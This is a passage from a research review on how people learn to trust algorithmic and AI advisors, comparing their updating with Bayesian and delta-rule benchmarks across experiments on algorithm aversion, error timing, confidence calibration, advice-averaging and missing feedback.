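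A larger change in a person's estimate after a failure than after a success does not prove bias. To show bias, a researcher has to compare each change with the prediction error that caused it, which is the gap between the estimate and the outcome. A person who raises her estimate from 90 percent to 91 after a success has closed a tenth of a 10-point gap. If she instead lowers it from 90 to 75 after a failure, she has closed a sixth of a 90-point gap, so her learning rate is higher for failures. Models of learning from prediction errors can estimate the two rates separately.

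Researchers can also test for a bias against errors by using mediocre advisors. When an ideal learner estimates an advisor's accuracy at 50 percent, a success and a failure should change that estimate by the same amount. Below 50 percent, a success should change it more. Someone biased against errors would still react more to failures in both cases. To show a bias against algorithms in particular, researchers need people to judge an algorithm and a human with the same record, after starting with the same expectations of both and holding them equally firmly.

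### The two experiments against the benchmark

In the picture experiment, failures moved trust 2.6 times as far as successes in one comparison and 3.1 times as far in the other. An ideal learner would show those ratios if they thought the aid was right 72 to 76 percent of the time. People's trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, or about 71 overall. If the trust ratings are read as estimates of accuracy, the ideal ratio is 2.4, and failures counted only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as they should have. The aid's true average accuracy was 80 percent, which gives an ideal ratio of 4, so people who knew how accurate it was would have reacted more unevenly than the participants did.

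These figures are rough because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy. The final ratings were also 6 to 13 points below the aid's true accuracy. If trust had fully settled by then, this gap would mean failures counted 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes. But low starting beliefs or using the scale cautiously would leave the same gap after forty trials.

People departed more clearly from the benchmark by blaming the aid for the consequences of its errors. When someone had first answered correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person's final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases.

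In the admissions experiment, people who had not seen the model perform overestimated its accuracy. They thought 47 percent of its forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth. The true figure was about 18 percent, based on the average of $1.78 that the forecasts would have earned over ten applicants. The next table shows how far people's estimates fell in this experiment and the larger airline experiment when they saw one forecaster perform. The starting figures come from people who saw no forecasts.

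| What people estimated | No forecasts seen | That forecaster seen | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| States they would rank perfectly themselves, out of 50 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

People lost confidence in the model because they had expected far too much of it, and they still overrated it afterwards. Suppose an ideal learner started with an estimate of 47 percent, gave that estimate the weight of 10 forecasts, and then saw the model succeed on 18 percent of fifteen forecasts. That learner would end at 29 percent, and people who watched only the model ended at 28 percent.

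People in the admissions task learned more about the model than about themselves. Watching the model removed 64 percent of the initial error in their estimate of its accuracy, while watching their own forecasts removed 42 percent of the error in their estimate of their own accuracy. By this measure, people judged themselves too leniently and the model about right. In the airline task the two figures were nearly equal, at 62 and 57 percent.

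Answers to another question in the airline task give the view more support. In the larger experiment, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would miss by 5.1 ranks on average and that they would miss by 8.1, an advantage of 3.0 ranks for the model. People who had seen ten forecasts from each put the misses at 6.5 and 8.3, an advantage of 1.8. The model's real advantage in those forecasts was 3.9, so accurate learning would have increased the perceived advantage, but it shrank. In the smaller experiment, however, the perceived advantage rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.3 ranks. People also answered these questions after choosing a forecaster, so some may have marked the model down to justify their choice.

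People's beliefs do not fully explain their choices either. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Low estimates of how often the model would be exactly right cannot explain this modest difference.

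Chance may have hidden the model's advantage from many people in the admissions task. Only about two thirds of those who saw both forecasters saw the model make the smaller average error. The difference was even harder to see under the bonus rule, because the model came within five percentiles 18 percent of the time and people did so 14 percent of the time. Assuming that each forecast succeeded or failed independently, only about half of the participants would have seen the model come that close more often than they did over fifteen forecasts, and three in ten would have seen it do so less often.

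This excuse does not apply to the airline task, where the model beat about nine in ten of the people who saw both its results and their own. People who saw the model beat them were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically clear in the larger experiment but not in the smaller one.

### The same errors from an algorithm and a person

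Whether to leave an advisor depends on the alternative as well as the advisor's record. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), the researchers told people the size of an AI's or a human forecaster's previous error and then asked which they preferred. People did not abandon the AI when both had made the same error. They also tolerated an AI that did worse than they had expected, as long as its error was no larger than they expected from a human. Someone who expects an AI to miss by 10 points and a person to miss by 20 would therefore keep an AI that misses by 15 and leave one that misses by 25. The researchers describe this as "quite rationally updating" the relative competence of the two.

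The same rule fits part of the admissions experiment. People who had watched only the model thought that 28 percent of its forecasts would earn the bonus, compared with 33 percent of their own, so it made sense for them to bet on their own. Their mistake was to overrate their own forecasts, which they had not yet been able to check. The rule fits less well for people who had seen both sets of forecasts. They thought that 37 percent of the model's forecasts would earn the bonus, compared with 32 percent of their own, but were still reluctant to choose the model.

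*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports an experiment in which 87 people predicted river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Everyone received the same advice, except that half were told it came from "an algorithm" and half from "an expert". The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost people 30 percent of their starting money, and good in every later round.

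People did not reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert after the bad forecast. The estimated difference in how the weight of advice changed was 0.01, or −0.08 after accounting for people's initial expectations. Between the second round and the last, the weight of advice rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, a large difference given the average weight of 0.36.

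The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a sizeable initial penalty. The margin of error around the first estimate runs from about −0.26 to +0.28. Participants could also see the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had good reason to treat one bad forecast as an exception. The engineer would be in a similar position if she knew how the model had done on last year's repairs.

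People seem to penalize algorithms more than humans when the advice stays bad. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's advice less than the human's throughout the period, even though both were equally inaccurate. The penalty was strong at first and tended to fade.

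A faultless learner's estimates also change most in the first few days, so the timing isn't evidence of bias. The difference between the algorithm and the person is harder to justify. After identical records, a faultless learner would rate the algorithm lower only if she had started with a lower opinion of it or held her opinion less firmly. For example, someone might expect an algorithm to be right 90 percent of the time with a prior strength of 2, and a person 70 percent of the time with a prior strength of 20. One failure each would lower her estimate to 60 percent for the algorithm and 67 percent for the person. People who know little about an algorithm could therefore start with a high opinion of it and still quickly stop using it. Chacon and colleagues measured how much advice people took, so their results don't establish how accurate people thought each source was.

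Learners might also forgive a person's errors because they expect the person to improve. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues thought that human forecasters were better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. If so, a person's early errors would predict later performance poorly and should count for less. But the human forecasters in those experiments did not noticeably improve. In the first experiment, their average error was about 27 percentiles both when they received feedback and in the later forecasts that counted for money.

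The largest comparison of identical records found no extra penalty for AI. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people 24 records of eight successes and failures. They told some people that the records were an AI model's stock-market predictions, others that they were a person's, and others that they came from dice. After each record, people decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The analysis excluded the fastest and slowest respondents. For both AI and human forecasters, people counted on success after about 20 percent of the mostly failing records and 80 percent of the mostly successful ones. After mostly failing records, they were slightly more willing to count on the AI than on the person.

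This experiment also tests whether people give failures too much weight in general. Half of the 24 records were mirror images of the other half, with every success changed to a failure and every failure to a success. Eight records had six successes, four had five, and the other twelve had three or two. Someone who weighed successes and failures equally, and had no other expectations, would count on success twelve times. Someone who gave failures double weight would do so only eight times, because three failures would outweigh five successes. People who thought they were judging an AI counted on success 12.4 times on average. They could have given failures extra weight only if they had started out optimistic enough to make up for it. However, they were looking at someone else's record, and none of the failures had harmed them.

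Some errors may put people off any advisor, human or algorithmic. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026) report that people avoid both kinds of advisor after seeing errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. A blatant mistake like this may reveal more about an advisor than an ordinary mistake does. This possibility matters most when people generalize from errors on tasks they find easy.

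### Being right more often or losing less

So far, every error has counted the same, but real errors differ in size. An advisor that is seldom wrong can still be the worse choice if its rare errors are large enough. Suppose that following one advisor gains a dollar nine times in ten and loses twenty dollars the tenth time. Its advice looks good most of the time, but following it loses an average of $1.10 per decision.

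*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies, with 1,351 people, on whether people learn to value advice that yields a higher average payoff or advice that is right most often. The researchers first collected advice from experienced participants, who tended to recommend whichever option was better most of the time, even when its average payoff was worse. New participants then chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know, with advice from both these participants and an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others the one that was better most often.

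People learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, favored the option that was better most of the time. This learning often overturned their initial preference for one kind of advisor. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which advisor's recommendations turned out better more often.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that people generally over-punish errors. If people gave too much weight to a rare, large loss, they would have moved away from the advisor that exposed them to it. Instead they seem to have kept something like a count of good and bad recommendations and given too little weight to how much each one gained or lost. The engineer could make the same mistake with a model whose repairs nearly always work but occasionally take down the whole billing system. She could estimate perfectly how often the model is right and still rely on it too much.

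### Errors that come early, late or in a run

For a faultless learner who believes that an advisor's accuracy is fixed, the order of outcomes doesn't change the final estimate, but it does change how much each outcome moves it. If she starts at 90 percent with a prior strength of 10, an error on the first trial lowers her estimate by 8.2 points. An error after thirty successes lowers it by only 2.4, because she has more evidence by then. After 31 trials with one error, her estimate is 95 percent either way. A larger drop after an early error is therefore not a sign of bias, but a difference that remains once people have seen the same number of successes and failures does depart from how a faultless learner would update.

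Writers on automation have long described a "first failure effect", which *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018) defines as the strong influence of a system's first failure on everything a user does with it afterwards. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) provides experimental support. In two experiments, people relied much less on a predictive algorithm if it made a substantial error when they had just started using it, and the effect lasted. When the error came after long use, they reduced their reliance less, and only for a while. The benchmark predicts the initial difference but doesn't explain why the effect of an early error lasts longer. When people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

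The timing of failures made no difference in a driving simulator either. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in an automated car that twice swerved hard into the next lane, either early or late in a drive of about fifteen minutes. Drivers rated their trust eight times. It fell immediately after the failures and later recovered fully, and the drop was no larger for early failures than for late ones. Everyone had already completed two drives with the automation, so even the early failures came after half an hour of experience. With about twenty people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

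Ebinger and colleagues also explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures damage trust more. In one, people rated their trust after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds, so late failures seemed more damaging. In another, the researchers added up the changes in trust during the session. People who met a failure early had time to report both the fall in trust and the slow recovery, but the session ended before people who met one late could do the same. This made early failures seem more damaging. Both results could arise even if every driver reacted to a failure in the same way.

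Ratings taken only at the end of a task can still show whether the order of outcomes affects people's final impression. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI classify fourteen images for military security or social media moderation. For most participants, it made one error, which came first, last or at a random point, so it got 13 of 14 right in each case. The timing and severity of the error both affected trust. The researchers warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a session to end well. Someone who suspects the classifier is getting worse has reason to give a final error extra weight, but one error is very weak evidence of a decline.

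Herold and colleagues compared records with the same outcomes in opposite orders, so that a run of at least four identical outcomes came either at the start or at the end. For AI and human forecasters, moving the successes to the end barely changed how often people expected another success. If anything, people judging the AI became slightly less confident after a recent run of successes. For dice, people clearly expected the run to end. The result for forecasters is close to the benchmark and does not support the idea that people dwell on the latest error.

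*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, also finds conflicting results on the timing of errors, and suggests that the effect of timing depends on the stakes, the severity of the error and what users expect. The evidence that early errors do lasting damage is strongest for people who are new to an algorithm and have little say in how to use its predictions.

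### How much of the asymmetry remains

The benchmark accounts for most of the difference between people's reactions to failures and successes. In the picture experiment, failures moved trust about three times as far as successes, which was 10 to 30 percent more than the benchmark. If failures count 1.3 times as much as they should, a learner's estimate of an advisor who is right 90 percent of the time settles at 87 percent, and her estimate of one who is right 80 percent of the time settles at about 75 percent. An error of three to five points matters when an overseer has to choose between her own judgment and a model that is only slightly better, but it is too small to explain why someone would abandon a model that makes half as many errors as she does.

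The evidence that people punish errors more than they credit successes is stronger for reliance than for perceived accuracy. Over 18 days, people used bad advice from an algorithm less than equally bad advice from a person. After seeing a model outperform them, some people bet on themselves even though they rated the model as more accurate. Correcting these people's estimates of the model's accuracy would not be enough to change their decisions.

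## The view that people learn well by correcting their prediction errors

Someone can learn how accurate an advisor is without counting its successes. She keeps one estimate in mind, compares it with each outcome and moves it part of the way toward what happened. Psychologists call this the *delta rule*, and those who think people learn competently usually have some version of it in mind:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

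The benchmark has the same form as the delta rule when it is updated after each outcome, except that a faultless learner's rate shrinks as outcomes accumulate, while the delta rule's rate stays fixed. How well a fixed rate works depends on how high it is and on whether the advisor's accuracy changes.

### Five outcomes and a fixed learning rate

Suppose the engineer starts with an estimate of 70 percent and has a learning rate of 0.2. She sees the model succeed twice, fail once and then succeed twice more. The table shows her estimates in percent.

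| Trial | Outcome | Old estimate | Prediction error | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 70.0 | +30.0 | +6.0 | 76.0 |
| 2 | Right | 76.0 | +24.0 | +4.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | Wrong | 80.8 | −80.8 | −16.2 | 64.6 |
| 4 | Right | 64.6 | +35.4 | +7.1 | 71.7 |
| 5 | Right | 71.7 | +28.3 | +5.7 | 77.4 |

With a prior strength of 10, the benchmark estimate of the model's accuracy would be 73 percent after these five outcomes, regardless of their order. But the engineer's estimate would be 82 percent if the error came first and 70 percent if it came last, because each new outcome gets a fifth of the total weight and reduces the weight of all earlier ones. After ten more outcomes, an old one has about a tenth of its original weight.

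Because old outcomes fade, her estimate never settles. If the advisor's true accuracy is r and the learning rate is a, the estimate ends up varying around r with a standard deviation of

√( a / (2 − a) × r × (1 − r) )

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a true accuracy of 90 percent, the scatter in the engineer's estimate is 10 points, the same as in a simple average of nine outcomes. It is still 10 points after a thousand outcomes. If she followed two models, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 95 percent, she would rate the better one lower about three times in ten.

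Her estimate is right on average, so she has no general tendency to underrate strong advisors. But each error cuts her estimate by a fifth, so right after an error she can't rate the model above 80 percent, however long its record. If she thinks she is right 85 percent of the time herself, she will go back to writing her own repairs after every error, at least until the model has succeeded a few more times.

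In return, the engineer notices quickly when the model changes. Suppose a learner who follows the benchmark starts with an estimate of 70 percent and reaches 90 after forty outcomes. If the model's accuracy then drops to 55 percent, that learner needs about fifty more outcomes to move halfway to the new level, while the engineer, with a learning rate of 0.2, needs about three. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) defends the delta rule as a reasonable approximation where conditions change and Bayesian relearning would take too much evidence.

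A lower learning rate gives a steadier estimate but a slower response to change. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) describes a simulation in which learners tracked an average that jumped without warning about once in fifteen observations. A learner whose updates grew after surprising observations made smaller errors than a delta-rule learner with any fixed rate.

### Which rule fits people's estimates

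Strickland and colleagues (2024) tested which learning rule people use by fitting eight rules to the series of estimates that each of 240 students had given in the vessel experiments. In most groups, the reliability of an automated aid changed without warning.

One rule was the benchmark formula, which gives all outcomes equal weight, with the starting belief fitted to each person. Another was the delta rule. A third combined two delta rules, one fast and one slow. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a wide gap suggests that the aid has changed. Three rules assumed that people recall one or a few past outcomes and answer from those. Another assumed that people keep their estimate until the evidence convinces them that it is wrong, then recompute it from the outcomes since the apparent change, and the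 last assumed that people never learn.

The researchers compared the rules using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves when a rule fits closely and worsens with each adjustable number in the rule. By convention, a gap of ten points in one person's data is very strong evidence for the better-scoring rule. The table gives the average gap per student, which is the total across all eight groups divided by the 240 students. The last column includes only students with a clear best-fitting rule, and gives the lowest and highest share of them that each rule described best in any group.

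| Rule | Points behind the fast-and-slow rule, per person | Share of people best described |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow delta rules | 0 | 17–48% |
| Single delta rule | 10 | 5–22% |
| Recall the latest outcome or the average of all | 30 | 0–17% |
| Revise only when the estimate seems broken | 30 | 4–37% |
| Recall one outcome, usually a recent one | 32 | 0–26% |
| Equal-weight Bayesian formula | 47 | 0–9% |
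| No learning | 52 | 4–47% |
| Recall what followed similar runs of outcomes | 133 | 0–4% |

The fast-and-slow rule fit students' estimates best in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, a model based on recalling one outcome fit better, but only because one student answered in an unusual way. The single delta rule fit less well because it could not capture both the jump in students' estimates after the latest outcome, which requires a high learning rate, and their slow tracking of the aid's reliability over dozens of vessels, which requires a low one.

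The equal-weight formula described one group's estimates worse than the rule with no learning, even though its main assumption was true for that group. The aid stayed 75 percent accurate throughout, so old outcomes were as informative as new ones. These students could not know that the aid's accuracy would never change, so it was sensible to allow for the possibility, but their reaction to the latest outcome cannot have been a response to real changes.

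### Good learning or only a good description

A rule can describe people's estimates well even when those estimates are not good. For the group whose aid started at 95 percent, the average fitted values were a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points. If a student with these values has both estimates at 95 when the aid makes an error, the slow estimate falls to 92 and the fast one to 62. The gap is just over 30 points, so she reports the fast estimate, 62. After one more success, the fast estimate rises to 75, the gap narrows to 17 points and she reports the slow estimate, which is still 92.

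An ideal learner would react less to an error than the student does and recover more slowly. Suppose this learner knew that the aid was always either 95 or 55 percent accurate and that it switched about once in forty vessels. After a long run of successes, she would put the chance that the next answer is right at 93 percent. One error would lower this to 81 percent, and the next success would raise it only to 85. The student is right to learn faster after a surprise, but she treats one error as strong evidence that the aid has changed and one success as nearly enough to dismiss that evidence.

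The slow estimate's weakness is that it can change too slowly. Average slow rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the groups. Someone who starts at 70 percent and learns at those rates from an aid that is right 95 percent of the time would reach between 78 and 90 percent after forty vessels, while the benchmark, with a prior strength of 10, reaches 90. At the lower rates, people who correct their prediction errors still learn too slowly. Evidence for the delta rule therefore doesn't count against conservatism, which concerns how far people change their estimates rather than how they change them.

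Strickland and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on how people use the slider. They added a general distortion of probabilities, such as a pull toward the middle of the scale, to every rule that allowed it. The fast-and-slow rule still ranked first, and the single delta rule ranked second.

### People who learn by other rules

No single rule describes everyone. For 83 percent of the students, one rule was clearly better than the others at describing how they learned. Among these students, the best rule was one of the two delta rules for between 26 and 61 percent, depending on the group. Students who never seemed to learn were most common when the aid's accuracy dropped least. They made up 47 percent of those with a clear best rule when accuracy fell temporarily from 90 to 70 percent, but only 4 percent when it fell to 30 percent.

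In the group whose aid started at 95 percent and then alternated, 37 percent of people revised their estimate only when it seemed wrong, and another 37 percent used fast and slow rates. People who revise only when their estimate seems wrong leave it unchanged for long stretches and then jump. But *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) describes a line of experiments in which people tracked a changing probability in such steps and were often quite accurate. The paper reports that accurate stepwise updating depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they enter their answers. The vessel experiments reset the slider after every answer, which may have made such steps less common.

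Biswas and colleagues fitted learning rules to people's estimates of their scripted AI's accuracy, and the equal-weight formula was again rarely the best fit. It best described only 6 of the 656 ten-trial sequences, while the ordinary delta rule best described 28. A delta rule with one rate for successes and another for failures best described 171, and only the rule with no updating best described more. These classifications are rough because the sequences were so short. The equal-weight formula was also at a disadvantage for a reason that has little to do with learning, since it implies a small change after nearly every outcome and most reports did not change.

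In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013), however, a Bayesian model predicted people's bets better than any version of the delta rule the researchers tried. They scanned the brains of 25 people while they watched human and algorithmic forecasters predict whether an asset would rise or fall. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, and on every trial participants bet a dollar on whether the forecast would prove correct. A fixed accuracy suits Bayesian learning. A bet also shows only whether someone thinks a forecaster is right more than half the time, so it would hide many of the changes in people's estimates that a slider records.

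In the model that best fit participants' behavior, people updated their estimate of the forecaster twice on each trial. They updated first when they saw the forecast, based on whether it matched what they expected the asset to do, and again when they saw the outcome. A faultless learner would have skipped the first update, because only the outcome carried any information about the forecaster. Among forecasts they probably agreed with, participants gave human forecasters more credit than algorithms for being right and penalized them less for being wrong. If the engineer learns this way, her estimate of the AI's accuracy will partly reflect how often it agrees with her.

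### Correcting for an AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, and the scores are often too high or too low. An overseer who sees whether the answers were right could learn to correct for this. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people do. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour had more dots, with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was correct and were told immediately whether it was, earning a cent for each correct judgement. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the AI's answer.

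The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores differed. In the standard group, correct answers usually came with confidence above 50 percent and wrong ones with confidence below it. In the overconfident group, all the scores were higher, so even a wrong answer typically came with about 50 percent confidence. In the underconfident group, all the scores were lower. In the reversed group, high confidence was a sign of error. An ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly in every group. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

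| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who used the overconfident AI ended up judging it as well as others judged the standard one. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first, but 19 percent by the last ten trials.

To explain this, Li and Steyvers used a delta rule that updates two numbers. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate that the answer is right, then

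log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is a person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in the AI's confidence. Both change after each answer in proportion to the prediction error. Over 50 trials, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group. The log term is zero when the AI is 50 percent confident, so people's estimate of how often such answers were right fell from 65 percent to 13 percent. They also came to respond much more strongly to differences in confidence.

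Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever outcomes best reveal how an AI's confidence is off, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI. In the group with the overconfident AI, the fitted learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. In the group with the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. The AI was right half the time in both groups, so right and wrong answers were equally common. If people had a fixed bias against errors, the rate should have been higher after wrong answers in both groups.

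The rates for w also differed, by much more, but they are weaker evidence. In the overconfident group, for example, the rate was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. Wrong answers in that group came with confidence near 50 percent, where the log term is close to zero and a prediction error hardly changes w whatever the rate. The data therefore provide little information about the rate after wrong answers.

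Many people did not learn to use reversed confidence. In that group, 44 percent got 60 percent or fewer of their judgments right over the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other three groups. Everyone seems to have started by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. Those who failed gave up that assumption, since their fitted w fell to about zero, but they did not adopt the opposite one, as the successful learners did with a w of −2.15.

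Participants in this experiment learned which answers to trust, but they were not asked to estimate how often the AI was right overall. The conditions were also very favorable for learning, because participants got immediate feedback on every judgment and the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones far more cleanly than most real systems' scores do. Under those conditions, most people corrected a large bias within about nine minutes.

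### Averaging one's own answer with the machine's

Someone who learns an advisor's accuracy well may still combine its answers with their own out of habit. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), examines how people do this. The 89 participants estimated what percentage of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's recommendation on most trials, and then answered again. After each trial, they saw the true percentage and how far off each answer had been. The recommendations were very accurate at first, then poor for a while, then accurate again.

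Love and colleagues asked whether people treat surprising advice differently. Someone whose first answer is far from the recommendation might doubt herself and move a larger share of the way toward it, or doubt the machine and move a smaller share. Averaging, in which a person moves the same share of the distance however large it is, best described 77 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases and 36 in both. Only four participants showed self-doubt in both phases, and none doubted the machine in both.

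This does not mean that people ignored what they had learned, because the share changed with the machine's accuracy. It changed far less than it should have, though. If a person's errors and the machine's are unrelated, the weight of advice that gives the most accurate final answer is roughly

best weight = own error² / (own error² + machine's error²)

The table applies this to the average errors in each phase, in percentage points.

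| Machine's advice | Own error | Machine's error | Best weight | Actual weight | Error of final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

People gave poor advice about the right weight but gave good advice far too little. Copying the machine would have more than halved their final error in both phases when it was accurate. A weight of 0.57 would make sense if they thought the machine's errors were nearly nine tenths as large as their own, but its errors were only a quarter as large. Participants saw the size of both errors after every trial, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why they gave good advice too little weight. Nobody asked them how accurate they thought the machine was, so it is unclear whether they underrated it or knew how good it was and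 still gave their own answer almost half the weight.

People also relied on the machine's record when they had no feedback yet on a new kind of advice. When the machine first gave a poor recommendation, which was often far from their own answer, they still moved halfway toward it on average, only slightly less than on the trial before.

People do something like averaging even when the advice is just one of two labels. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs how likely it was that a person was over 21. An AI then labeled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their answer. The researchers collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after a recommendation.

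Bayes' rule and averaging predict different patterns. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time for both age groups, and it announces "Under". Someone following Bayes' rule who was 95 percent sure that the person was over 21 would fall 12 points, to 83, while someone at 60 percent would fall 33 points, to 27. Someone who averages, moving 30 percent of the way to zero, would fall about 29 points from 95 but only 18 from 60. People's changes followed the averaging pattern. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of, and hardly moved when it confirmed a belief they already held fairly firmly.

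Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation to people over and under 21. The same pattern appeared in both groups. In both, rules that mix the old belief with the recommendation predicted people's answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule.

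## The view that missing feedback, not faulty learning, is the limit

Most people in these experiments saw the right answer after every trial, but overseers seldom do. If a repair undercharges some customers, the engineer may not find out until somebody audits the accounts. Some advice, such as an opinion on what caused last year's outage, may never be confirmed or refuted. On the fourth view, this lack of feedback matters more than how well people learn. People can form a usable estimate of a model's accuracy if they see outcomes promptly, but otherwise even good learners have to judge the model by something else, usually how often it agrees with them.

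### The same models with and without the answers

The most direct evidence comes from the four experiments by Jones and colleagues. The students who rated a model as unreliable and still followed it were in the first experiment. Participants first answered thirty two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with a language model. On the first four, the researchers had it always, half the time or never argue for the right answer, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

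The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the advisor's answer on that fifth question. In the first two experiments, it was a question they had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had got right with the most confidence. In the fourth, it was one they had felt confident about, whether or not they had got it right.

| Experiment and advisor | Answers shown? | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
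|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded many more of them than one that had always been wrong. Without the answers, the model's record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, the model that had always been wrong did slightly better among people who didn't see the answers, at 48 percent against 38, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best test because the researchers decided at random who would see the answers,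 whereas the first two ran at different times with different students.

The pattern was similar when the model sent only a one-line hint naming an answer, so people didn't need a conversation to learn from its record. Conversation made the model more persuasive regardless of its record.

Seeing outcomes mostly lowered people's reliance. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the language model in 83 percent of its first disagreements, before it had any record, and with human advisors in 50 percent of theirs. After the model had given four correct answers, people sided with it 90 percent of the time. People who trust a model from the start have little room to trust it more, so withholding outcomes mainly keeps them from learning to trust a bad model less.

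People thought that the always-right human advisors and the always-right models had made errors about equally often, but this good record improved reliability ratings only for the models. Jones and colleagues suspect that the humans' explanations were the reason. Many of these advisors were defending an answer they did not understand, and even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the model.

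Four outcomes are very few, and the experiments could detect their effect only because the models differed so much in accuracy. A faultless learner who started at 70 percent with a prior strength of 10 would reach 79 percent after four right answers and 50 percent after four wrong ones. If the two models had been right 90 and 80 percent of the time, her estimates would have averaged 76 and 73 percent, a difference too small to detect with groups of about fifty people. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether feedback would help an overseer tell a good model from a slightly better one.

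Nor does feedback guarantee good use of advice, as Love and colleagues' participants showed when they gave an accurate machine too little weight.

### Rejecting a claim without doubting its source

Participants who never saw the answers could still recognize some bad arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the model won 81 percent of its disagreements with them when it argued for the true answer and 48 percent when it argued for a false one. With one-line hints, which contained no argument to examine, true answers had no advantage.

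This ability depended on how confident people were in their answers. Across all four experiments, counting only questions where the model's record could not explain the difference, arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage of about 17 points over people who were 90 percent confident and about one point over people who were 50 percent confident.

Rejecting the model's false claims did not make people rely on it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. An engineer might similarly reject a suggested repair that looks wrong to her, get no feedback on it, and trust the next suggestion as much as before.

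People's beliefs about the model may have changed slightly even though their reliance on it did not. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the answers, students rated how often the model had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the model that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was never right. In the first experiment, with the answers shown, the averages were 3.0 and 5.6. The small difference without answers did not reappear in the third experiment, where people's estimates of the model's errors followed its record only if they had seen the answers.

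### What agreement reveals about accuracy

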